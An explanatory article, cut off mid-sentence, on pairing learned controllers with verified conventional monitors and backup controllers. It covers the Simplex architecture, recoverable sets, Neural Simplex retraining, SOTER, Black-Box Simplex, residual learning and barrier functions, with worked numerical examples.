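# Pairing a learned component with a conventional monitor or controller, and when this works

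## What is a hybrid design, and why pair a conventional component with a learned one?

A hybrid design is a control system that pairs a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, with a conventional component that keeps the system safe when the learned one makes a mistake. Engineers write the conventional component by hand, from explicit rules or physical models, and can review and verify it by established methods. A phone's speech recogniser is a learned component, and a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C is a conventional one. The learned component often performs better, but nobody can yet verify it to the same standard.

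In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) paired a neural network with a simple classical controller to balance a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a motor-driven rotating arm. The network calculates the motor command, and a short program, isolated from the network on the same chip, tracks the state of the pendulum. The program accepts the network's command as long as the classical controller could still recover the pole from that state. When the pendulum nears the limit of the states it could recover from, the program disconnects the network and applies the classical controller's command instead. Other designs adjust the network's command. For example, if the network's output is 12 volts and the safe limit is 10, the motor receives 10. Nesti and colleagues report that the fallback prevented faults on the pendulum and on a small rover,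 though they concede that balancing a pendulum does not strictly require a neural network.

### Why tests and proofs fall short

A test shows what a component does with only one input, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call standard testing insufficient where errors are intolerable. For example, VGGNet-16, a well-studied image classifier, takes 150,528 numbers as input for each picture. If each number can have 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits, which is far too many pictures to test.

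Engineers of conventional software start from a specification and can trace the code back to it, even though the software's input space is also vast. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that they do this. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that machine learning breaks this assumption, because a training set replaces the specification. The training set is necessarily incomplete and often contains few dangerous situations. A measured error rate gives only a statistical guarantee, and retraining can produce a structurally different network even from the same data, so an earlier safety assessment may not carry over. For some tasks, a complete specification may not exist. Salay and colleagues give the example of recognising a pedestrian, where a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall removes some false detections but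 specifies almost nothing else about what a pedestrian is.

An attacker can also cause a learned model to give a confident wrong answer by altering an image imperceptibly or placing a printed patch in the scene. Engineers can search for such inputs before deployment, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the step from "the attack failed" to "the model is robust" an invalid inference.

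Formal verification proves that a network has a property instead of testing it on samples. Given a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a required property ψ, the verifier must show that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. In practice, it searches for a counterexample and proves the property by showing that none exists. Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that no change smaller than some ε to a given, correctly classified image alters its class.

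Many verifiers work with bounds instead of exact values, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how this loses precision. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a network compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then z = y₁ + y₂. Since z equals 2x₁, its true range is −2 to 2. A method that treats y₁ and y₂ as independent intervals gets −4 to 4. The wider range is sound because it contains the true one, but if the requirement is z ≤ 3, the method can only return "unknown". Sharper methods keep track of the shared inputs. Complete methods split the problem into smaller pieces until they reach a definite answer or run out of time. In the worst case that time grows exponentially, because robustness verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLUs, common units that pass positive numbers and output zero for the rest.

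Within these limits, verification tools have improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet-16. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties concern a change to a single pixel. ACAS Xu, one of the smaller benchmarks, is for aircraft collision avoidance and has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. To include transformers, the architecture behind language models, the benchmark's proposers had to cut two image classifiers to two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters, which left them about 60% accurate. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, also warns that a bug in a verifier's underlying solver could invalidate a proof.

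Proving that a language model behaves correctly on all inputs is infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, query a number of inputs proportional to the size of the whole set. Proof becomes tractable only where a formal description, such as a grammar, defines the set of inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) adds the problem of specifying what to prove. Proving that a network's output is stable under small changes to one picture doesn't show that a car will brake in time, and a proof about a network helps only when it has been connected to the requirements of the whole system.

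A hybrid design shifts the safety argument from the learned component to the conventional one. Nesti and colleagues treat the network as untrustworthy by definition, so their case for safety depends on the conventional parts and the isolation that protects them.

### Watching, limiting and taking over

The monitor checks the system's state or the learned component's output while the system runs. Like a smoke alarm, it can fail in two ways. A false alarm is an intervention against a safe output, as when a smoke alarm sounds over burnt toast. A missed hazard is an unsafe output that the monitor lets through, as when the alarm stays silent while a sofa smoulders. If false alarms are frequent, the system loses the performance that engineers installed the learned component to provide.

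A safety filter passes safe outputs unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as it can. Similarly, a delivery van's speed limiter doesn't affect the accelerator up to 90 km/h, then keeps the van from going any faster. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes shielding, a related technique, as overriding control inputs to ensure safety.

When the monitor overrules the learned component, a backup controller takes over. This is a simple, verified controller that keeps the system safe, though it need not perform as well as the learned component. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) compares an airliner's oxygen masks with its pressurised cabin. The masks are less comfortable, but they keep passengers alive. In a switching design, the monitor hands control to the backup controller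 when the system gets close to danger. A hospital's emergency generator works this way, with a relay that detects a power cut and connects the generator. The best-known switching design in control engineering is the Simplex architecture.

The backup controller often has to bring the system to a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without unacceptable danger. For example, a lift is in a safe state when it is standing at a floor with its doors open. An aircraft in mid-air has no safe state it can reach quickly, so its backup controller must keep it flying.

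Whether the backup controller can succeed depends on when it starts. The recoverable set contains all states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. Consider a car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so at that speed it is inside the recoverable set when it is 30 metres from the wall but outside it at 20 metres. A monitor that waits until the car hits the wall would start the backup controller too late.

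### From factory upgrades to neural networks

Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex because factories were afraid to change working software, a problem unrelated to machine learning. Their 1995 report describes a plant that never adopted a process improvement that had succeeded on a pilot line, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority output. But the copies share the same design errors, and majority voting makes upgrades awkward, because an improvement has no effect until most of the computers run it, and by then a bug in the new version brings the system down.

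In Simplex, two redundant controllers may issue different commands as long as both satisfy the stated requirements. The report separates safety requirements, which exclude states that cause damage or injury, from performance requirements such as speed of response. An old, trusted controller can then secure safety while a new one improves performance. For a demonstration, the developers invited spectators to insert bugs into the running software that balanced an inverted pendulum. According to the report, control could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a vapour deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

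Sha (2001) made this a general principle in the article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which questions the belief that diverse software is robust. Foo's slides on the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reproduce its model, in which a program of complexity C, written with effort E, has reliability e^(−C/E) over a fixed period. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single team's program has a reliability of 0.905. If three teams each write a program with a third of the effort, each program has a reliability of 0.741, and a majority vote among them has 0.833, even if their faults are independent, which nobody can assure in practice. In this model, the vote matches the single program only when total effort reaches about 22. Sha concluded that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

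Sha uses sorting to show how such a core works in a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In the example, engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast one under a timer, allow it to rearrange items but not to add, delete or alter them, and check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program contains, and would be even if a human did the sorting in its place.

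Control is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution was to check the state the command would lead to. The system accepts the command if the simple controller could still maintain stability from that state, and rejects it if it might lead to instability. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller. The secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been used for over 25 years.

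None of this depends on how the complex part was built, and Foo's slides already name neural networks as candidates for it. Phan and colleagues explicitly used one in the *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which pairs a neural controller, trained for example by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), with a verified one. Later work extended the pattern to groups of machines, each with its own local safeguard. This is substantially harder, according to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), because safety then also depends on how the controllers interact. Zheng and colleagues now propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots.

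### Physics-informed models and ensembles

Engineers also call physics-informed models "hybrid." These models combine learning with known physical equations, usually through a training penalty on predictions that violate the equations. The penalty can make violations rarer, but it doesn't provide a separate check on the output while the system is running, so the model is still a learned component that needs a monitor.

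An ensemble combines several learned models. Salay and colleagues recommend running pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets side by side, and treating disagreement as a sign of possible failure. Agreement is weaker evidence that the recognisers are right, because they can fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components, and gives this as a reason to combine different kinds of algorithm or sensor. The parts of a hybrid design differ more than those of an ensemble, because it pairs a learned component with a conventional one that is simple enough to verify.

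Whether a simple program can guarantee the safety of a complex one depends on the task, because the simple program must be able to recognise danger and respond to it. In sorting, one pass through the list finds every error. Controlling the hydraulic pressure in a vehicle's clutch also involves definite quantities that a program can check. Trajectory planning, which means choosing a car's path and speed through traffic, is closer to an open-ended task like minding a toddler, where nobody can list every situation in advance or fully write down rules for acceptable answers.

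## How does a monitor decide when to switch to a backup controller?

The monitor in a switching design switches to the backup controller when the learned component's next command could take the system out of the recoverable set. It tests for this in every control cycle by predicting where the system could be by the next check.

### One control cycle

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. At the start of a cycle, its sensors measure its state, which consists of its speed and its distance from the wall. The learned component receives the state and proposes a command, for example to accelerate at 1 m/s². The monitor then uses a physical model of the robot to calculate which states the robot could reach before the next check if it followed the command, including the worst case, in which the motors respond more strongly than they should. It tests whether the backup controller could still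 stop the robot before the wall from all of these states. If so, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the monitor discards it and the backup controller brakes the robot.

When Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum, they ran the monitor every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. Calculating how close the pendulum is to the limit takes less than half a microsecond, whereas the neural network's command can take almost the full 4 milliseconds to arrive. The monitor also checks that a new command has arrived, so the backup controller can take over when the network's command is late or wrong.

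Monitors differ in which commands they consider. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the monitor predicts the effect of the command the network has just proposed. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for robots in which the monitor accounts for every command the learned component could issue. This is more cautious, but the prediction stays valid even if the learned component changes its command before the next check.

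### Computing the recoverable set

The formal definition in *Neural Simplex Architecture* uses three symbols. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s one time step after command a, let β(s) be the backup controller's command in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set R is then the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

- R ∩ U = ∅, which means that no state in R is unsafe.
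- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R, which means that the backup controller never takes the system out of R.

The monitor must switch whenever the learned command a would lead to a state f(s, a) outside R. If wind or friction can also affect the next state, the second condition must hold for every disturbance the designers allow for.

For most real machines, R is too complicated to calculate exactly, so engineers look for a smaller set inside it that still meets both conditions. The monitor will then raise some false alarms in the part they left out, but if the set is too large, the monitor will miss hazards.

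A common way to find such a set is to use a Lyapunov function, V, which gives each state a number. The number is zero at the point where the backup controller should hold the system and positive everywhere else, and it falls as long as the backup controller runs. Similarly, friction only reduces the energy of a marble in a bowl, so a marble that starts at rest below the rim can't get out. A system that starts in a level set of V, meaning the states where V is below some value c, stays in that set under the backup controller. If the level set contains no unsafe states, the monitor can use it in place of R.

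For example, suppose a quantity x drifts away from zero at a rate equal to x, and a motor can push it back at a rate of at most 1. The backup controller always pushes back at full strength. Take V = x². Its rate of change is 2x² − 2|x|, which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero. The level set x² < 1 is therefore recoverable. If x starts at 1.2, it keeps growing even with the motor at full strength.

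With several state variables, V is usually a weighted sum of their squares and products, written xᵀPx, and its level sets are ellipsoids. Nesti and colleagues computed the matrix P for the pendulum's two angles and two angular speeds, choosing the largest ellipsoid that contains only states from which the backup controller brings the pole back upright. They scaled P so that the ellipsoid's boundary is xᵀPx = 1. They tested the ellipsoid by running simulations from points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup controller failed in none of them. They concede that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

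Nesti and colleagues also left out the prediction step. Their monitor evaluates only the pendulum's present state, so a single bad command could in principle push the pole past the point of recovery before the next check. They accepted this risk because the processor had little time to spare, the ellipsoid is a cautious estimate, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That may be reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but the system's safety then depends partly on testing.

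Lyapunov functions are easiest to find for simple systems. If the system's equations and limits are linear, engineers can find a backup controller and a switching rule together by solving a standard optimisation problem called a linear matrix inequality. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no equally direct method exists for nonlinear systems.

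The main alternative is reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach within a given time. The exact set generally can't be computed, so *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) encloses it in boxes. For example, if a robot is driving at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², then after half a second its speed is between 7.5 and 11 m/s and it has travelled between 4.4 and 5.25 metres. A box with these ranges as its sides contains every possible outcome, but also some impossible ones, such as travelling 5.25 metres and ending up at 7.5 m/s. Including impossible states can cause false alarms, but it can't make the monitor miss a hazard.

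Engineers can run this analysis backwards before deployment, starting from the unsafe states and finding every state that could lead to them. The monitor then only has to look up the current state. But the work grows quickly with the number of state variables. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* estimates that the number of points needed to check a whole state space on a grid grows exponentially with its dimension, while the number needed along a single trajectory does not.

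This is a reason to run the analysis forwards from the current state while the system is operating, but the analysis must then finish in time. The algorithm in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) first computes a result with coarse time steps, then repeats the calculation with finer steps if time remains. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) distinguishes such "proofs on demand" from fixed sets and from algebraic switching conditions that engineers derive in advance. All three approaches involve a trade-off between computing time and caution.

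### The safety proof and its assumptions

The safety argument is an induction over control cycles. Suppose the system is in R at one check. The monitor accepts the learned command only if every state the system could reach by the next check is also in R. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup controller runs and keeps the system in R, by the second condition of the definition. In both cases, the system stays in R through the next check. If it starts in R, it therefore never leaves, and because R contains no unsafe states, it never becomes unsafe.

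The argument assumes nothing about the learned component, but it does depend on several other things:

- The system starts in R.
- The model covers everything the real system can do, including the strongest command its motors can carry out.
- The monitor knows the state, or knows it to within a margin that the calculation includes.
- The backup controller really does keep the system in R.
- The monitor finishes each check on time, and the backup controller starts on time.
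- The set U includes every state that is actually dangerous.

*Synergistic Simplex* applies the idea to obstacle perception in vehicles. Its proof makes a similar formal assumption, that the safety software is operating within the limits for which its designers declared it valid. A monitor can't establish from the proof alone that this assumption holds.

### What a slow monitor costs

The robot and the wall show how the check interval enters the calculation. Let the robot's speed be v and its distance from the wall d. The learned component can accelerate it by at most a, the backup controller brakes it at b, and the monitor checks every T seconds. In the worst case, the learned component accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The robot then covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it needs another (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The monitor may let the learned component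 continue only if

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d.

A robot moving at v = 10 m/s that can accelerate at a = 2 m/s² and brake at b = 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, which is the distance required if the monitor checks continuously. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot could travel 1.01 metres before the next check and then need 10.4 metres to stop, so the required distance is 11.4 metres. With a check every 0.5 seconds, the two distances rise to 5.25 and 12.1 metres, for a total of 17.35 metres.

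Rearranging the left side gives v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2). With these numbers, each metre the robot could cover between checks adds 1.4 metres to the required distance, because it would also be going faster when it began to brake.

A slow monitor is therefore still safe as long as the formula uses its true check interval, but it has to intervene earlier. At distances between 11.4 and 17.35 metres, the slower monitor brakes when the faster one would let the robot continue, which reduces performance.

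If a monitor runs more slowly than its designers assumed, it may switch to the backup controller too late. Suppose they assumed 0.1 seconds between checks, but the next check comes after 0.5 seconds. The monitor lets the robot continue when the robot is 12 metres from the wall. By the next check, the robot may be 6.75 metres from the wall and moving at 11 m/s, and at that speed it needs 12.1 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

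The monitor's computing time also affects how far ahead it must look. If it checks every ε seconds and the calculation takes almost that long, the result arrives only at the next check and has to remain valid until the one after. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* concludes that the monitor must look 2ε + h seconds ahead, where h is the time needed for a fail-safe reaction, such as stopping a vehicle. The robot's formula already includes stopping, so a monitor that needs the whole half second to compute would have to use T = 1 second, which would make the required distance 25.4 metres.

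The monitor can be less strict if it can rely on the actual command instead of assuming the worst possible one. Suppose the learned component outputs a gentle braking command of 1 m/s², and the robot is certain to carry it out for the full 0.5 seconds. The required distance then falls from 17.35 to 13.9 metres.

Engineers may also want to vary the interval, since frequent checks and commands use processor time that other tasks need. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes computing a set of backup controllers for different sampling periods, and switching between them by a rule that keeps the system safe and stays within a limit on computing resources.

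### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, a controller that had issued an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. This is simple and cautious, but until then the system performs only as well as its backup controller. Later designs return control automatically. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), this is one of the monitor's two actions, which it takes once the system is safe and stable again.

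Returning control to the learned component as soon as the proof permits is often too early. Near the boundary of R, the backup controller might move the system slightly inwards, and the learned component might then push it back out in the next cycle. The proof still holds during this rapid switching, but the commands jump back and forth and the system makes little progress. A thermostat avoids a similar problem by turning the heating on below 19 °C and off only above 21 °C.

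A monitor can similarly set a stricter condition for returning control to the learned component than for letting it keep control. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues have the monitor switch to the backup controller when xᵀPx reaches 1 and return control only when it falls below 0.1. Because the expression is quadratic, the state must then be about two-thirds of the way from the boundary to the balance point. They chose the threshold by trial. On their rover, a human operator must also acknowledge an emergency stop before the network can drive again.

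*Neural Simplex Architecture* derives the gap for another small rover from its braking distance. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. With an extra centimetre for obstacles that stick out between its sensor beams, it needs 0.41 metres of free space at top speed. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch for the next four time steps. To get that far from obstacles, the backup controller stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives on.

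An artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin automatically to people with diabetes, has no such obvious distance. The monitor instead simulates the network in control for ten time steps and returns control to it only if the simulation shows no switch back to the backup controller. The simulation takes the network's behaviour into account, so the backup needn't stay in control as long as it would under a worst-case rule.

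Even a well-timed handover can produce a sudden jump in the command. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids this by using a weighted mixture of the two controllers' outputs, while safety filters avoid a full handover by altering the learned command. However, separate proofs for the two controllers don't cover their mixture, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes mixed designs as hard to certify formally.

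### Neural Simplex and retraining

If a network regains control unchanged, it may make the same mistake again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* therefore retrains it while the backup controller is running. The network continues to propose commands, which go to a simulation instead of the motors. A command that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set receives a large penalty, and other commands receive a reward that depends on performance.

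Phan and colleagues started the rover from 10,000 random positions among 12 fixed obstacles. The monitor switched to the backup controller in 456 of these runs, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. They then tested successive versions of the network without a monitor, each from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
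|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Continuing the original training was much less effective than retraining, even with three million more samples, probably because retraining concentrates on situations the rover encounters. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the table mainly shows how well the network adapted to a familiar environment. The rover would still need a monitor for the eight remaining failures.

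Retraining helped even more with the artificial pancreas. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. However, Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the first version, which left a lot of room for improvement. The backup controller can only turn the insulin pump off, because no command can remove excess insulin once it has been delivered.

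They also found that a monitor can spoil training if it corrects mistakes without penalising them. In one experiment with an inverted pendulum, the monitor replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup controller's, and the network learned only from the replacements. The resulting networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, apparently because training on corrected commands alone had taught them little about which commands to avoid. Networks that were penalised for their own unrecoverable commands issued none.

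*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors retraining the network on the backup controller's commands after a switch. The system has already carried out these commands, so there is no need to simulate what the network's own proposals would have done. Phan and colleagues avoided such samples and warned that a network trained to copy the backup controller may lose performance. Avoiding the simulation therefore risks losing some of the advantage of having a learned component.

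### SOTER and the late backup controller

In SOTER, a framework by Desai and colleagues, a programmer supplies a learned or otherwise untrusted controller, a backup controller, a check interval Δ and two regions of states. The compiler then generates the monitor. The larger region corresponds to the recoverable set, because the backup controller must be able to keep the system in it indefinitely. The smaller region may contain only states from which no sequence of commands can take the system out of the larger region within 2Δ.

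The monitor switches to the backup controller if any command could take the system out of the larger region within 2Δ. Looking only Δ ahead wouldn't leave the backup controller time to act after the monitor detects the danger. Control returns to the untrusted controller when the system enters the smaller region, where that controller is guaranteed to keep control for at least one interval. The backup controller must be able to bring the system to the smaller region from anywhere in the larger one, so that the system doesn't stay in backup mode forever.

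Desai and colleagues tested this on a surveillance drone. With the untrusted controller alone, the drone finished a short course in 10 seconds but sometimes collided. It took 24 seconds with the backup controller alone and 14 seconds with both controllers and a monitor.

A second monitor protects the drone's battery. It lands the drone if any command could, within 2Δ, leave too little charge for a safe landing. For example, if landing takes up to 10% of a full charge and a command could use up to 2% within 2Δ, the monitor intervenes below 12%. It permits normal flight again only above 85%. The battery's charge changes more slowly than the drone's position, so this monitor can check less often.

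In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres, backup controllers took control and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The untrusted controllers were in control for more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each case the monitor had switched, but the operating system didn't run the backup controller soon enough for the drone to recover.

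The proof assumes that the backup controller runs on time. The crashes happened when an ordinary operating system ran it late, so they don't contradict the proof, but they happened even in a simulation without wind or moving obstacles. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they left that for later work.

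### Black-Box Simplex and unverified backups

Neural Simplex and SOTER both need a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, and that proof can be difficult for a nonlinear system. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement by having the monitor check one complete plan at a time. The plan begins with the learned component's proposed command and continues with commands from the backup controller. It must end in a state, such as standing still, that stays safe if the last command repeats forever.

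The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system remains safe throughout. It then sends the first command to the motors and stores the rest. If the next plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the stored plan. The induction is over plans instead of states. The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor only replaces it with another safe one, so a safe plan is always available, even if both controllers are faulty.

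A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It shows that the learned component stays in full control if its commands are always recoverable, if the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and if the monitor accepts every safe plan. In practice, a weak backup controller makes the system slower or clumsier but not unsafe.

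In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units, when the required minimum was 1.7. If sensors are inaccurate or disturbances push the robots off course, simulating one path isn't enough, and the monitor has to use reachability analysis. For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, that analysis took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

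Another simulation involved groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. An ordinary autopilot proposed the direct route, and the unverified backup used neural networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that is also one of the verification benchmarks. Its designers had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, two of them came within 175 feet of each other under the original system, and any distance under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet.

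The monitor also reduced unnecessary avoidance. The networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, far more than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and kept them closer to their direct routes. With 15 aircraft, where the original system failed, the smallest separation under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

That half-foot margin is meaningful only because the simulated aircraft follow the monitor's model exactly. With wind or measurement error, the monitor would need reachability analysis for nonlinear equations with 240 state variables, which Mehmood and colleagues didn't attempt. They argue that an accurate model isn't an unusual requirement, since conventional control design needs one too.

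The simulation could also be too slow. Their program simulates a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. One processor simulating all 15 in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, and a plan for 15 converging aircraft probably has to extend further than that. Dividing the work among several processors would help. Without enough computing power, the aircraft would remain safe on their stored plans but follow their direct routes less often.

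## How can a conventional algorithm limit a learned one without replacing it?

A conventional algorithm can limit a learned component by restricting the commands that reach the motors, while the learned component stays in control. The simplest methods examine only the command. More demanding methods also use the system's state and a model of how the system moves, so engineers can guarantee properties of the state, such as that a robot never hits a wall.

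### Fixed limits

A fixed limit keeps the command within a set range, as in the earlier example where the motor received 10 volts instead of 12. A rate limit restricts how much each command can differ from the last. If the voltage in that example may also change by at most 50 volts per second, and the limiter runs every 10 milliseconds, each command can differ from the last by at most half a volt. When the network's output jumps from 4 volts to 12 and stays there, the motor receives 4.5 volts, then 5, and reaches 10 volts with the twelfth command.

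The limiter needs no model of the machine, and engineers can verify it completely because it consists of a few comparisons. It prevents the motor from receiving too high a voltage or too sudden a change, whatever the network outputs. But it does not guarantee that the machine ends up somewhere safe. A fixed limit that permits accelerating at 1 m/s² in an empty hall, where this is harmless, also permits it a metre from a wall, where it is dangerous.

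Limiting the rate of change can even cause a collision. The robot from the previous section, moving at 10 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose it is accelerating at 2 m/s² when it has to brake, and its acceleration can change by at most 10 m/s² each second. Full braking then takes 0.7 seconds to build up, and the robot needs almost 15 metres to stop. The limiter therefore has to exempt emergency braking from the limit.

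### Constrained residual learning

In residual learning, a conventional controller calculates the command and a network adds a correction to it. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) divides the task so that the hand-designed controller handles the part engineers can already solve, and the network learns to deal with effects such as friction and contact. Constrained residual learning also limits the size of the correction, either to a fixed amount or to a fraction of the conventional command.

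Staessens, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2021), in *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning*, tested a network that makes limited corrections to a conventional controller's command. They used a slider-crank, the mechanism that connects a piston to a rotating shaft. Industrial controllers have to work under many operating conditions, so they are rarely ideal for any one, and the network adjusts the command to suit the current conditions. The safety argument is that a robust controller can already withstand disturbances such as a changing load, and a bad correction is another disturbance. Staessens and colleagues proved that the combination is stable for a broad class of mechatronic systems. A limit proportional to the conventional command kept the slider-crank safer during training than a fixed limit did, but it prevents any correction when the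 conventional command is zero.

A later extension covers nested controllers, where the output of one controller is the target for the next. In a simulated vehicle drivetrain with two electric motors, one network could adjust each conventional command by up to 20%. After training on a 5.5-hour driving cycle, it reduced the average speed error on a one-hour test drive by a mean of 14.7% across 20 runs. Four separate networks trained at the same time reduced the error by only 0.5%, because each had to learn while the others kept changing the system. A wider limit allowed a larger final improvement but also larger errors during training.

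Even a small correction can make a system unstable. In an example from the previous section, a quantity x drifted away from zero at a rate equal to x, and a motor pushed it back at a rate of 1. A network that can change that push by up to 20% can weaken it to 0.8. If it does so when x is 0.9, x grows, and it continues to grow as long as the network keeps weakening the push this way. The correction stays within its limit, but it shrinks the recoverable set from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.8. Small corrections can also build up a large movement if they come at the right moments, as pushes on a swing do.

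A stability proof must therefore show that the conventional controller has enough strength in reserve to withstand the network's worst possible correction. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) calculates this reserve for a robot arm that should settle within a distance r of its target. The reserve determines how much disturbance can remain after the network's correction. This limit grows with r², so if the remaining disturbance is four times the limit, the arm settles only within 2r. The calculation is cautious because it allows for a correction in exactly the wrong direction, although training pushes the network towards the right one. But the proof depends on how well the simulations used to estimate the disturbance match the real robot.

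The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) gives a more general condition. The tracking error stays bounded if the conventional controller alone makes errors shrink exponentially. Learned corrections of this kind have improved drone landings, where the airflow near the ground is hard to model. *Data-Informed Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines a stability analysis with tests on a simulated seven-joint arm and a real three-joint arm.

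Without such an analysis, the limit is weaker evidence. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026) limits the learned torques in a simulated leg-rehabilitation robot to 5, 3 and 2 newton-metres, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the correction is always smaller than the conventional torque. When the conventional torque is close to zero, a correction within the limits can exceed it. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) therefore restricts the correction's direction and gain as well as its size.

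*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) adds a check based on a learned Lyapunov function. On an idealised two-joint arm, the correction reduced the average tracking error over ten runs from 0.531 to 0.409 radians, but increased the spread from 0.001 to 0.107 radians. An earlier training run with a larger limit had diverged, so the final version used a smaller one. The check was active about 9% of the time during training, but *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) mentions a similar design in which this figure reached about 70% on arms with many joints, leaving the network little influence.

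### Control barrier functions

A safety filter can be more selective if its limit changes with the state. A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

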